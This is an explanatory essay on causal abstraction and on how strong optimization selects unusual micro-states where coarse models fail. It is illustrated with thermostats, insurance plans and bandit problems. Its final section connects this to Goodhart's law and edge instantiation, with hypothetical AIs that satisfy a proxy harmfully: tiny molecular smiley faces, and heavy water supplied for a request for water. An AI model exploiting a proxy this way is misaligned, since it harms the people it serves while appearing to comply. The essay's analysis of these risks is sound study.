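# How strong optimization breaks coarse abstractions by selecting unusual underlying states

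## Coarse variables and the detailed states beneath them

A coarse variable, or macro-variable, is a quantity that summarizes many detailed ones. The average temperature of a room summarizes the temperature of every pocket of air in it, and an employment rate summarizes whether each of millions of people has a job. A micro-state specifies the value of every detailed variable. Many micro-states can give a coarse variable the same value, and each of them is a micro-realization of that value. People reason with coarse variables because there are usually too many details to track (a litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules) and because the details make no difference for most purposes.

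A belief about a coarse variable may be true of nearly all the detailed states beneath it and false of a few. This does little harm while those few rarely occur. According to one argument, however, they stop being rare once a strong optimizer acts on the coarse variable. An optimizer is any process that searches many options for one with a high score, and such a search, on this argument, tends to end in exactly the unusual states where the belief is false.

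To judge the argument, we need an exact account of what it means for a coarse description to work. The theory of causal abstraction, which computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers have developed over the past decade, offers one.

### A thermostat and two models of a room

For example, somebody works at a desk in a room, and the heating is meant to keep the desk warm. The room's air can be divided into 1,000 cells of equal mass, each with its own temperature. A thermostat runs the heater until the average temperature of the cells reaches 70°F.

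A causal model of this room consists of variables and equations. In the version Beckers and Halpern (2018) use in *Abstracting Causal Models*, some variables, such as the weather, get their values from outside the model, and a full setting of these outside variables is called a context. Every other variable has an equation that fixes its value from the rest. The detailed model of the room has 1,000 cell temperatures and a desk temperature. The desk's equation sets its temperature to the average of the few cells around it. The coarse model has only two variables, the room's average temperature and the desk temperature, and a cruder equation that sets the desk temperature equal to the room's average.

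An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and lets the rest of the system respond. In the model, the modeller replaces the equation for each of those variables with its chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening differs from observing. Someone who reads 70°F off a thermometer learns that the room reached that temperature in one of the usual ways, but someone who sets the room's average temperature to 70°F may do it in an unusual way.

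The abstraction map τ connects the two models by taking each micro-state to its coarse description. Here it averages the 1,000 cells and leaves the desk temperature unchanged. Interventions need a translation too. Setting the cells to any 1,000 values that average 70°F becomes "set the average to 70°F" in the coarse model. The translation is therefore many-to-one, and the coarse intervention doesn't specify which values to use.

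### When an abstraction is exact

There are two ways to get a coarse prediction about a detailed intervention. One can carry out the intervention in the detailed model, wait for the result and summarize it with τ. Or one can summarize the intervention first and run the coarse model. The abstraction is exact if both routes always arrive at the same place. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

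τ( L(u, i) ) = H( u′, ω(i) )

L is the detailed model and H the coarse one. A context is u and its coarse version is u′, while i is a detailed intervention and ω(i) its coarse translation. The equation must hold for every context and for every intervention the modeller allows. Mathematicians say the two routes "commute" when it does, so this is the commuting condition. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) had earlier stated it for probabilistic models, where both routes must lead to the same probability distribution over coarse outcomes.

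If every cell in the room is set to 70°F, the detailed and coarse models both predict a desk at 70°F, so the two routes agree. If instead 100 cells in a far corner are set to 520°F and the other 900, including those around the desk, to 20°F, the average is still (100 × 520 + 900 × 20) / 1,000 = 70°F. The coarse model still predicts a desk at 70°F, but the desk is at 20°F. The abstraction error for this intervention is the 50-degree difference between the two routes. The example of a room with one superheated corner and the right average comes from Beckers and colleagues, with figures added here for illustration.

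Rubenstein and colleagues proved that averages can form an exact coarse model in linear models where one group of variables drives another. The two group averages do so if every driving variable has the same total effect on the driven group, meaning that every column in the matrix of coefficients has the same sum. If a unit of any driving variable adds the same amount *a* to the downstream total, then that total is *a* times the upstream total, plus noise, no matter which variable the unit came from. The total heat in the room's air meets this condition because every cell counts equally towards it, but the desk temperature does not because it depends on only a few cells.

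Setting a coarse variable has no definite effect when the detailed variables beneath it have unequal effects. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023) give a minimal example in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*. Two detailed variables each drive one downstream variable, with different multipliers, and the coarse variables are the two sums. Suppose the multipliers are 1 and 3. An upstream total of 10 then produces a downstream total of 10 if all of it is in the first variable, 30 if all of it is in the second, and something in between for a mixture. The effect of setting the total to 10 therefore depends on how it is divided. Zhu and colleagues point out that unequal multipliers are the general case. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses a similar two-variable model, in which one can add any number *c* to one variable and subtract it from the other without changing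 the average. This shifts the downstream total by *c* times the difference between the multipliers, so the error can be arbitrarily large unless something limits *c*.

Rubenstein and colleagues describe a real example from medicine. Doctors once regarded total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease, and researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and Rubenstein and colleagues report a consensus that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. A diet that raises either one raises the total, so the trials had carried out the same coarse intervention through different changes in LDL and HDL.

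### Allowed interventions

Whether the commuting condition holds depends on which interventions it has to cover. Rubenstein and colleagues made this explicit by giving each model a set of allowed interventions. They illustrate this with a room that has two light bulbs and a window, where the experimenter cannot reach the switch and there are no curtains. The experimenter can remove either bulb, both, or neither, and the model covers only those four cases. They also warn that their own examples of exact abstraction, including the averaging result, would stop being exact if the sets of allowed interventions were larger.

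Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those the modeller cares about, for instance because the modeller controls them. Their example is an election with 99 voters and two possible advertisements. The detailed model tracks each vote. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and tracks only the group totals and the winner. The coarse model is exact if the advertisements are the only allowed interventions. If someone could also fix voter 3's vote, it would be unclear which coarse intervention this corresponds to. Beckers and Halpern say that clustering makes sense only if the clustered variables "work the same way" under the allowed interventions.

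For the thermostat, a modeller might allow only one kind of intervention, which is to run the heater with its fan on until the average temperature reaches a chosen value. If the fan mixes the air perfectly, the temperature at the desk always equals the average and the coarse model is exact. The superheated corner does not count against the model because the modeller does not allow cells to be set one by one.

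The fewer interventions a modeller allows, the easier the commuting condition is to satisfy. Beckers and Halpern show that under the 2017 definition, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if each has a single possible context and the only allowed intervention is doing nothing. They respond with stricter definitions, in which the translation of interventions has to follow from τ itself and the match has to hold in every context. But even under a strict definition, the claim covers only the allowed interventions, and someone may still be able to make others, such as heating one corner of the room.

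### Worst-case error and average error

Exact abstractions are rare outside mathematics. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) say this is partly because abstraction simplifies a description by ignoring minor differences, which tends to lose information. They propose looking for abstractions that hold over a whole set of environments. Beckers and colleagues hold that coarse models in science are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is not exactly right for any real gas but is still extremely useful. Their main example is a climate model that reduces maps of wind speed and sea-surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific to two coarse variables. One state of the coarse temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, and the model's predictions are close to the actual outcomes but not exact.

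So the practical question is how large the error is. Each pair of a context and a detailed intervention has its own error, and one has to combine a great many of them into a single number. Beckers and colleagues offer several ways to do it:

| Definition | Over contexts | Over detailed ways of carrying out one coarse intervention | Over coarse interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | worst case | worst case | worst case |
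| 4.4 | average | worst case | worst case |
| 4.8 | average | average | worst case |

Definition 3.2 takes the largest error anywhere. Definition 4.4 brings in probabilities for the contexts and averages over them, but it still looks for the most damaging detailed intervention. The important change comes with Definition 4.8. It relies on what Definition 4.7 calls an intervention distribution, which gives, for each coarse intervention, the probability that any particular detailed intervention is the one that carries it out. The error of a coarse intervention is then its average over those ways of acting. (The maximum over coarse interventions remains, so "average-case" here means average over implementations. A model that does badly whenever someone sets the thermostat to 90°F gets no credit for doing well at 70°F.)

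The same coarse model can be useless when judged by its worst-case error and fine when judged by its average error. Suppose that when the thermostat is set to 70°F, the heater and fan keep the desk within one degree of the average with probability 0.999, and with probability 0.001 the fan jams and the desk ends up at 20°F. The worst-case error is 50 degrees, but the average error is at most 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 50, or about 1.05 degrees.

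Beckers and colleagues defend the average because the point of an abstraction is often "to be able to exclude rare low-level boundary cases". The ideal gas law, for instance, may be meant to refer only to gases in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not have in mind a room with one corner superheated and the rest frozen. They add that people often know what an intervention does only at the coarse level, but tend to know something about its mechanism. For example, a heater with a fan that circulates the air will most likely leave the temperatures fairly even.

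That defence is good, but it depends on the fan, which makes the superheated corner improbable. The probabilities describe one mechanism for getting the room to 70°F, so we can't use them to draw conclusions about a different mechanism that produces the same average. Zhu and colleagues raise the related difficulty that there are so many detailed interventions that practitioners will struggle to agree on how to weight them. They propose a "natural macro-intervention", which sets the coarse variable to a value while leaving the micro-states beneath that value with the distribution they have when nobody intervenes. They show that causal relations between coarse variables survive aggregation under this condition. In the room, this would mean producing 70°F by the same mixture of routes through which rooms normally reach it.

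Much recent work measures error by an average because averages are easier to estimate. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures of coarse models on ten simulated systems. These included a gas of interacting particles, described coarsely by the gas laws, and a crowd of jostling particles, described coarsely by the heat equation. Only the causal measures reliably distinguished good coarse models from bad ones. The measure they recommend averages the error over randomly sampled interventions, and about 30 samples were enough to detect a bad model in most of their systems.

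A coarse model can pass a fair test and still be badly wrong in rare cases. Méloux and colleagues built small neural networks that rank the items in a list, and paired each with a faulty coarse model that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happens in one of every *n* lists of length *n*, and the number of samples needed to catch the fault grew in proportion to *n*. In general, an error that affects a fraction *p* of cases takes on the order of 1/*p* samples to find. The jammed fan occurs in one case in a thousand, so 30 random trials have about a 3% chance of including it at least once, and a 95% chance takes roughly 3,000 trials.

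### Typical states

Averaging requires a distribution, here over micro-states or ways of acting. The base distribution, P, is the one under which people found the abstraction to work. For the thermostat, P describes what the heater and fan ordinarily do to the 1,000 cells. A typical state is one from the set that carries nearly all the probability of P.

A typical state need not be the most probable one. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the number of heads falls between 550 and 650 in about 99.9% of runs. The sequences with close to 600 heads are the typical ones, but the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads in a row. Each toss is more likely to come up heads than tails, so changing any tail to a head multiplies the sequence's probability by 1.5. All heads is therefore more probable than any particular sequence with 600 heads by a factor of 1.5⁴⁰⁰,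 or about 10⁷⁰.

The all-heads sequence has a probability of about 10⁻²²², so nobody will ever see it happen. There is only one such sequence, whereas around 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600 heads. The result is almost always a typical sequence because there are so many of them, although they are still a small minority of all possible sequences, fewer than one in a thousand of which have between 550 and 650 heads.

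Statements about coarse variables tend to describe typical states. "About 60% of the tosses come up heads" is true of practically every sequence that anyone will produce by tossing this coin, but false of the single most probable sequence, which is all heads. "A room at 70°F has a comfortable desk" is true of practically every room that a heater and fan bring to 70°F. In both cases the exceptions are possible, but tossing the coin or mixing the air almost never produces them.

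An average-case guarantee therefore applies only to actions drawn from P. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) uses a stronger guarantee for a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. It bounds how far an action's expected payoff can change when the learner judges it through an approximate abstraction. The bound covers every action, including whichever one the learner ends up choosing, so its error terms have to be large enough for the worst action. In the room with the superheated corner, that means 50 degrees. The smaller figure of 1.05 degrees applies only when the heater and fan determine how the room gets to 70°F. An optimizer instead compares ways of acting and takes the one that scores best, and the score may well depend on details that the coarse variable leaves out. An average-case guarantee may therefore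 not hold for the action an optimizer chooses.

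## Why a strong optimizer finds the states where an abstraction fails

An average-case guarantee may not hold for an optimizer's choice, but it takes a further argument to show that the abstraction will actually fail there. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many micro-realizations share the same coarse value.
2. The abstraction fails on some of them, meaning that its error there is large.
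3. The optimizer can reach at least one of these failing states.
4. Something in the optimizer's objective or its costs favours the failing states over those where the abstraction holds.
5. So a strong optimizer selects a failing state.

Premise 1 holds for practically any coarse variable. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical and depend on the system, on what the optimizer can control and on how it ranks its options, so they can hold for one optimizer but not for another acting on the same system. The conclusion also requires the optimizer to be strong, meaning that it compares enough options, or searches cleverly enough, to find a state where the abstraction fails.

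Premise 4 can hold in two ways. States where the abstraction fails may score higher than other states. Or they may score no higher, because the objective depends only on the coarse variable, but be the easiest way to bring that variable to its target.

### Failing states within reach

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a small example in which premises 1 and 2 hold. Two companies sell three insurance plans. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst interested in price labels plans 1 and 2 "cheap" and plan 3 "expensive". As with total cholesterol, the effect of the coarse choice depends on how it is carried out, because a customer who chooses "cheap" could get either plan 1 or plan 2.

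An exact abstraction allows no such difference between values that share a label, a requirement Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. Méloux and colleagues note that statistical physicists have the same requirement and call it macroscopic invariance. According to Xia and Bareinboim, people generally assume the condition when they apply an abstraction but can rarely check it, because they seldom have the true detailed model. The condition fails if the abstraction loses any detail that matters downstream, so Premise 2 is probably true of most coarse variables in everyday use, though many of the failures will be small.

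Like Beckers and colleagues, Xia and Bareinboim treat a coarse intervention as a probability distribution over detailed ones. In their example, claims succeed at a rate of 0.9 under cheap plan 1 and 0.1 under cheap plan 2. Customers of the two companies taken together hold these plans equally often, so the overall success rate for cheap plans is 0.5. But an insurer that has promised to offer a cheap plan and wants to pay out as little as possible would sell only plan 2, and the rate would fall to 0.1. The 0.5 figure was based on the companies' earlier mix of plans, which the insurer replaces with its own choice. This is the score route, since the insurer's objective depends on a detail that the label "cheap" leaves out. A customer looking for the best cheap plan would choose plan 1 instead, and the rate would be 0.9.

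Whether an optimizer can reach a state where an abstraction fails depends on what it can control. Méloux and colleagues built a system in which an input of 0 or 1 determines an intermediate variable, which in turn determines an output. The intermediate variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the two inputs only ever produce 0 and 2. A faulty coarse model of this system makes a wrong prediction only when the intermediate variable is 1. An optimizer that controls only the input can never cause this error, but one that can set the intermediate variable directly can cause it by choosing 1.

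An optimizer can also reach failing states through variables that the coarse model leaves out. In another system by Méloux and colleagues, the output normally follows the input, but a hidden backup path also switches the output on whenever two further variables, *a* and *b*, differ. The coarse model, which ignores *a* and *b*, is exactly right as long as both stay at zero, but an optimizer that gains control of either one can make it wrong. So a change in what the optimizer can do may make premise 3 true even though the system and the coarse model stay the same.

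### The score route: one failure in a million

Suppose that one micro-realization in a million fails, with an error of 100, and the rest have no error. The average error is then 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001. A tester who checks a thousand micro-realizations at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But a search over ten million candidates from the same distribution will find about ten failures on average, and the probability that it finds none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 0.00005.

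The effect of optimization depends on the sign of the error. Say the coarse model predicts a score of 50 for every candidate. If the failing candidates actually score 150, a search that keeps the highest score will return one of them almost every time, and the error at the chosen candidate is a million times the average error. If they score −50 instead, the same search rejects all ten, so a strong optimizer is safer than a random choice.

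The failing candidates also have to beat the best of the ordinary ones. So far every ordinary candidate has scored exactly 50. Suppose, more realistically, that scores follow a bell curve around that mean with a standard deviation of 10, and that failing candidates get 100 points on top. The best of ten million ordinary candidates will be about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, at 103, and the best of the ten failing ones will be at about 165, so the search still usually returns a failing candidate. With a standard deviation of 40, however, the best ordinary candidate scores about 262 and the best failing one about 212, so the search usually returns an ordinary candidate. The two scores are equal at a standard deviation of roughly 27. The search therefore favors a rare failure only if the failure's bonus is large compared with the normal spread of scores.

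Selection strength is often measured in bits, where one bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Picking out one candidate in a million takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A computer can easily search that many candidates, and an optimizer that does better than random sampling may need fewer trials. For example, suppose a system with 20 switches fails at only one of its 1,048,576 settings. If each correct switch raises the score a little, an optimizer can flip the switches one at a time, keep every change that helps, and reach the failing setting after 20 trials. If the score changes only when all 20 are correct, the optimizer has nothing to guide its search and needs on the order of a million trials. So the number of candidates an optimizer has examined can be a poor guide to how rare a state it can find.

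### The cost route: a room with 100 cells

To compare how much heat different states require, suppose a smaller room has 100 cells of equal mass, all at 50°F, and the target is an average of 70°F. If one unit of heat warms one cell by one degree, heating every cell by 20 degrees takes 100 × 20 = 2,000 units. Heating a single cell by 2,000 degrees, to 2,050°F, and leaving the other 99 alone also takes 2,000 units, and the average is again (99 × 50 + 2,050) / 100 = 70°F.

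Heating the whole room evenly and heating a single cell reach the same target with the same heat, but only even heating needs a fan. If running the fan costs one cent, an optimizer that minimizes cost will heat the single cell. A desk anywhere else in the room stays at 50°F, 20 degrees below what the coarse model predicts. The desk stays cold because the objective doesn't specify how to distribute the heat and spreading it evenly costs slightly more, not because the optimizer is rewarded for a cold desk.

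Countless uneven arrangements give an average of 70°F without a fan, such as heating ten cells to 250°F, so the fan's cost alone does not favour the most extreme one. Any further cost, however small, will decide among them. Such states are rare under the base distribution, but that offers little protection. A heater with a fan would almost never produce a cell at 2,050°F, but a planner that compares the two methods can choose the one that does.

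Failures on the cost route are harder to notice than failures on the score route. An operator who expected a score of 50 and got 150 has a reason to investigate, but the operator of the room asked for an average of 70°F and got exactly that. The optimizer also saves the same cent whether the desk ends up at 50°F or 65°F, so the size of the failure makes no difference to it.

In a real room, uneven heating might well cost more than even heating. Ordinary heaters can't reach 2,050°F, and a surface at that temperature radiates about 500 times as much heat as the same surface at 70°F. Hot air also mixes with cold air unless something keeps them apart, so maintaining one superheated cell would require insulation that costs more than a fan. Premise 4 is therefore empirical. Averaging the temperatures is enough to show that the uneven room satisfies the objective, but whether an optimizer would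 choose it depends on the actual costs.

### What tests of the average error can detect

If failing states are rare under the base distribution, testing may not find them before an optimizer does. Méloux and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark is the broadest study of such tests. Each of its ten systems has a detailed simulation, a coarse model known to be valid and a hand-built abstraction map between them. The systems range from a circuit that adds two-bit numbers to the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor. In another system, the detailed simulation follows individual predators and prey, and the coarse model is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which track only the two population sizes.

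For each system, Méloux and colleagues also made faulty versions by changing the coarse model, the map or the conditions. In the gas simulation, for example, they raised the density or lowered the temperature until the ideal gas law broke down. After scaling the results, they required each measure to give a valid coarse model an error of at most 0.10 and a faulty one at least 0.15. They then ran six smaller experiments, including the two with the unreachable value and the hidden backup path. In these, the faulty model either looks the same as the valid one to a passive observer or fails only under particular interventions. The measure they propose, the Causal Abstraction Error, was the only one to detect all six faults. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, detected two.

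The Causal Abstraction Error is an average over sampled interventions. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, had used the largest error instead, to get a "robust, worst-case scenario" evaluation. Méloux and colleagues chose the average because it is "easier to estimate by sampling". That is a fair reason, because the average of a random sample is a good estimate of the overall average, while the largest error in a sample only shows that the true maximum is at least that large. Finding the maximum is itself an optimization problem.

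An average also depends on how the tester samples. One version of the Causal Abstraction Error picks coarse variables at random, gives each a random value, and then samples a micro-state that produces those values. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas had warned that a similar step in one of their own measures, which spreads probability evenly over all the micro-realizations of a coarse value, may be "physically meaningless". For instance, a heater with a fan does not produce every arrangement of temperatures equally often, and neither does an optimizer that uses the fan less.

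As the list-ranking networks showed, detecting a fault that affects a fraction *p* of inputs takes on the order of 1/*p* interventions. Méloux and colleagues add that this number depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the network. If a fault affects one case in a million, a tester needs about three million random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing it. The 30 interventions that were enough for most of the benchmark would reveal it about 0.003% of the time.

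Even a tester who sees the failure may not notice it in an average. The valid coarse model of the list-ranking networks makes no errors, so any error shows that a model is faulty. Most coarse models outside mathematics are slightly wrong everywhere. If the ordinary error is 1, a one-in-a-million failure with an error of 100 raises the average to about 1.0001, a difference nobody would notice. An optimizer on the score route responds only to the highest score, so the other 999,999 cases don't hide the failure from it. Testers could also search deliberately for large errors. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, choosing each new intervention adaptively to expose invalid abstractions quickly.

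### When the best coarse action is also the best detailed one

A decision-maker may care less about whether an optimizer ends up in a failing state than about whether the action that looks best in the coarse model is the best one available. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, studied this question for bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among actions with unknown payoffs. They used an abstraction map to connect a detailed bandit to a coarse one, and asked whether the best action in one corresponds to the best action in the other.

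They proved that it need not, even when the abstraction is exact. In one of their counterexamples, the learner has two actions and the detailed model has three possible payoffs. The coarse model records payoffs of 1 and 1.1 as "0" and a payoff of 1.2 as "1".

| | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Detailed average | Coarse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.115 | 0.40 |
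| Action B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The coarse model predicts the chance of a "1" correctly for both actions, so the abstraction error for the coarse payoff is zero. Yet action B is better in the coarse model, and action A is better in the detailed one. A often yields 1.1 where B yields 1, and the coarse model treats these payoffs as equal. This example involves no rare or unusual state. The problem arises only because the decision-maker values the detailed payoff rather than the coarse one.

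Zennaro and colleagues therefore add a second quantity to the abstraction error, which measures how much the map distorts the payoffs themselves. The sum of the two, here called the total error, is the earlier worst-case bound on how much an action's average payoff can differ between the models. The best action in the detailed model is sure to remain the best in the coarse model if the total error is less than half the gap between its average payoff and the runner-up's. This is because moving to the coarse model can lower the best action's average payoff by at most the total error and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. If the two average payoffs are 10 and 8, a total error below 1 is enough. In the counterexample the gap is 0.015, so this guarantee requires a total error below 0.0075, but the total error is at least 1.115 − 0.40 = 0.715.

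This condition is strict when many detailed actions share a coarse description. The coarse model gives all of them the same payoff, so their true payoffs can differ from each other by at most twice the total error. The best detailed action can beat every other by more than that, as the guarantee requires, only if no worse action shares its coarse description. The 100-cell room doesn't meet this condition if the payoff is the temperature of the desk. "Set the average to 70°F" covers one action with a payoff of 70 and another with a payoff of 50, so the total error is at least 10 degrees and the best action would have to beat every other by more than 20 degrees.

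A weaker guarantee applies when someone picks the best action in the coarse model and carries it out in any way. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* shows that the loss, compared with the best detailed action, is at most twice the total error. The bound is useful when the total error is small, but in the one-in-a-million example the error can reach 100, so the bound allows a loss of up to 200, however rare the failure is.

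The same paper describes a safer way to use a coarse model. Its algorithm first tries out the coarse actions and discards those that fall short of the best by more than a threshold, ideally twice the total error. It then tests, in the detailed model, every detailed action that corresponds to a remaining coarse one. The experiment simulated an epidemic in ten communities, where the learner could lock down one community at a time to minimize infections. The coarse model merged the ten communities into four. With 20 trials in the coarse model followed by 100 in the detailed one, and a low enough threshold, the algorithm did better than a standard learner that chose among all ten communities from the start.

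The coarse model worked well here partly because the best detailed action corresponded to the best coarse one. The algorithm also used the coarse model only to narrow the options, then made its final choice by results in the detailed model, which would have revealed an inferior way of carrying out a good coarse action. The main limitation is that the theoretical guarantee requires the learner to know the total error in advance, and finding that error takes a lot of experimentation.

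### When the conclusion does not follow

However strong an optimizer is, it can't select a state where the abstraction fails unless it can reach that state. An optimizer that controls only the thermostat setting, in a room where the heater always runs with its fan, can't superheat a corner, so the coarse model holds for every setting it could try.

The conclusion also fails if neither the score nor the cost favours the failing states. Suppose all ten million candidates score the same and cost the same, so the optimizer picks one at random. About ten of them are failing states, so the chance of picking one is about one in a million, the same as before the search, and a larger search would not change it. Without premise 4, more optimization leads to more failures only if the optimizer breaks ties by a rule that happens to prefer unusual states.

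Premise 4 can also be false when the score or the cost penalizes the failing states. If the optimizer's score includes the temperature of the desk, the single hot cell no longer ties with the even room, and a strong optimizer will use the fan despite its cost. The same can happen if the designer builds the coarse description around the objective. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning problems in which actions change a system's state with some probability. It groups together states that fulfil or violate a given property for the same reasons. On several standard benchmarks, the resulting abstractions were small and still yielded near-optimal plans for the original, detailed problem. An optimizer can therefore choose well using a coarse model, at least when the details the model omits make little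 difference to the objective.

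## How this failure relates to Goodhart's law and edge instantiation

Some writers on AI safety expect that, by default, the details a coarse model omits will make a large difference to the objective. They usually argue in terms of a proxy, which is a quantity that somebody optimizes in place of the one they value. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn may optimize their test scores. A room's average temperature is also a proxy if somebody optimizes it because they want a warm desk.

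### The case for expecting failure by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the problem. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, argues that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy U will in effect seek out places where U is higher than V, the true value people hoped U would match. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile, because it looks for very high values of U, and U is more likely to be very high where it overstates V.

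When many bidders in an auction estimate what an item is worth, the winner has probably estimated too high. Likewise, an agent that estimates the value of many actions and picks the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated that action. Suppose five actions are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. None of the estimates is biased, yet the agent will pick one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, because the highest of the five noisier estimates is usually higher than all five of the more precise ones.

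On this view, a more powerful AI makes the problem worse because it searches more options and finds smaller flaws. Telling the AI to treat U as an estimate of V may not help either, since the search will also exploit any mistake in how the designers define "estimate of V". But LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has yet given a convincing account of exactly when the curse applies, and it does little harm in some cases. For example, if the proxy and the goal have a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high goal value. The harm therefore depends on how the proxy diverges from the goal.

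### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that at least four different mechanisms can produce this result, and illustrated them with basketball:

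| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise in it | Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches extreme values, where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
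| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | Someone who wants to be taller practises basketball, because good players are tall |
| Adversarial | Other agents exploit the proxy for their own goals | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is inexact, but it is mild. The option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice, though its true value is lower than the score suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's original law covered this case, and considers the adversarial category too broad to be useful.

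The extremal kind is the closest to the argument about abstractions. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, people have fitted a simple formula to the range they observed, where the terms it omits are small. Suppose the goal is M − 0.01M², where M is the proxy, but people assume it equals M. While M stays below 10, they are wrong by less than 1. If an optimizer raises M to 100, the goal is 0, and at 200 it is −200. The true relationship does not change, but the omitted term matters only at high values. They note that this is common with complex systems, because people usually build their models from observations made before anybody optimized the system.

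In the second form, change of regime, a formula that is exactly right for the observed range fails beyond it because a different process takes over. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the near-ground relationship perfectly could still choose the wrong height for a very tall turbine.

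*Goodhart Taxonomy* also describes how a limit on what is possible can turn a good proxy into a bad one. Proxy and goal again follow a joint bell curve, but only points inside a circle around the average can occur. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5 standard deviations (figures added here for illustration). The typical goal value is then 0.8 times the proxy, up to the edge of the circle, where the proxy is about 3.9 and the goal about 3.1. Raising the proxy further means giving up some of the goal. At a proxy of 4.5 the goal can be at most 2.2, and at the maximum of 5 it is 0, the average. Weak optimization therefore improves both, but very strong optimization maximizes the proxy without improving the goal.

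### An ordinary value realized in an unusual way

An abstraction failure can be any of the four kinds of Goodhart failure. It is extremal when someone raises the pressure of a gas by packing in more of it until the ideal gas law no longer holds. It is regressional when a coarse model's estimates contain small random errors for every action and an optimizer picks the action with the highest estimate. It is adversarial when the insurer keeps its promise of a cheap plan by selling only the one that rarely pays out.

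The 100-cell room, where the optimizer heats a single cell, is a causal case of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form metric manipulation, which means setting the metric without affecting anything else. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, one can test for a causal effect by checking whether it disappears when one samples a situation with the desired proxy value instead of intervening to produce it. The effect does disappear here, since an ordinary room that happens to be at 70°F will almost certainly have a warm desk, while the desk is cold in the room that the optimizer brought to 70°F.

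The main difference from extremal Goodhart is that the coarse variable never takes an extreme value. An average of 70°F is an ordinary room temperature, and only the micro-state beneath it is strange. A comment under Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* gives a similar example, in which someone asks an AI for water. The AI knows of two forms, normal and heavy water, and supplies equal amounts of each. Heavy water looks like normal water, so the person thinks they got what they asked for, but they would become seriously ill if they drank little else for long enough.

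This difference matters for prevention. For extremal effects, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to unfamiliar conditions. This doesn't help when the target is an ordinary average of 70°F. An alarm for extreme averages wouldn't go off either, although a thermometer on the desk would reveal the problem.

Manheim thinks people should be able to avoid regressional and extremal effects by optimizing less and checking more often. He considers causal effects harder to avoid because doing so requires knowing what causes what, which is difficult in complex systems. If he is right, abstraction failures at ordinary values may be among the harder ones to prevent.

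### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, describes a related problem. If people give an agent a formula meant to reward some outcome X, the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of what is possible. This solution may be a very unnatural instance of X, or something people would not call X at all. He presents this as a hypothesis about advanced agents and expects most simple fixes to fail.

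His best-known example goes back to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train AIs on pictures of smiling people and give them the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Halving the diameter of the faces lets the same amount of material make eight times as many, so an AI that maximizes their number will make each one as small as it can. A random object that counts as a smile might also surprise people, but Yudkowsky stresses that ambiguity alone doesn't explain this result, because the search systematically favours the smallest faces.

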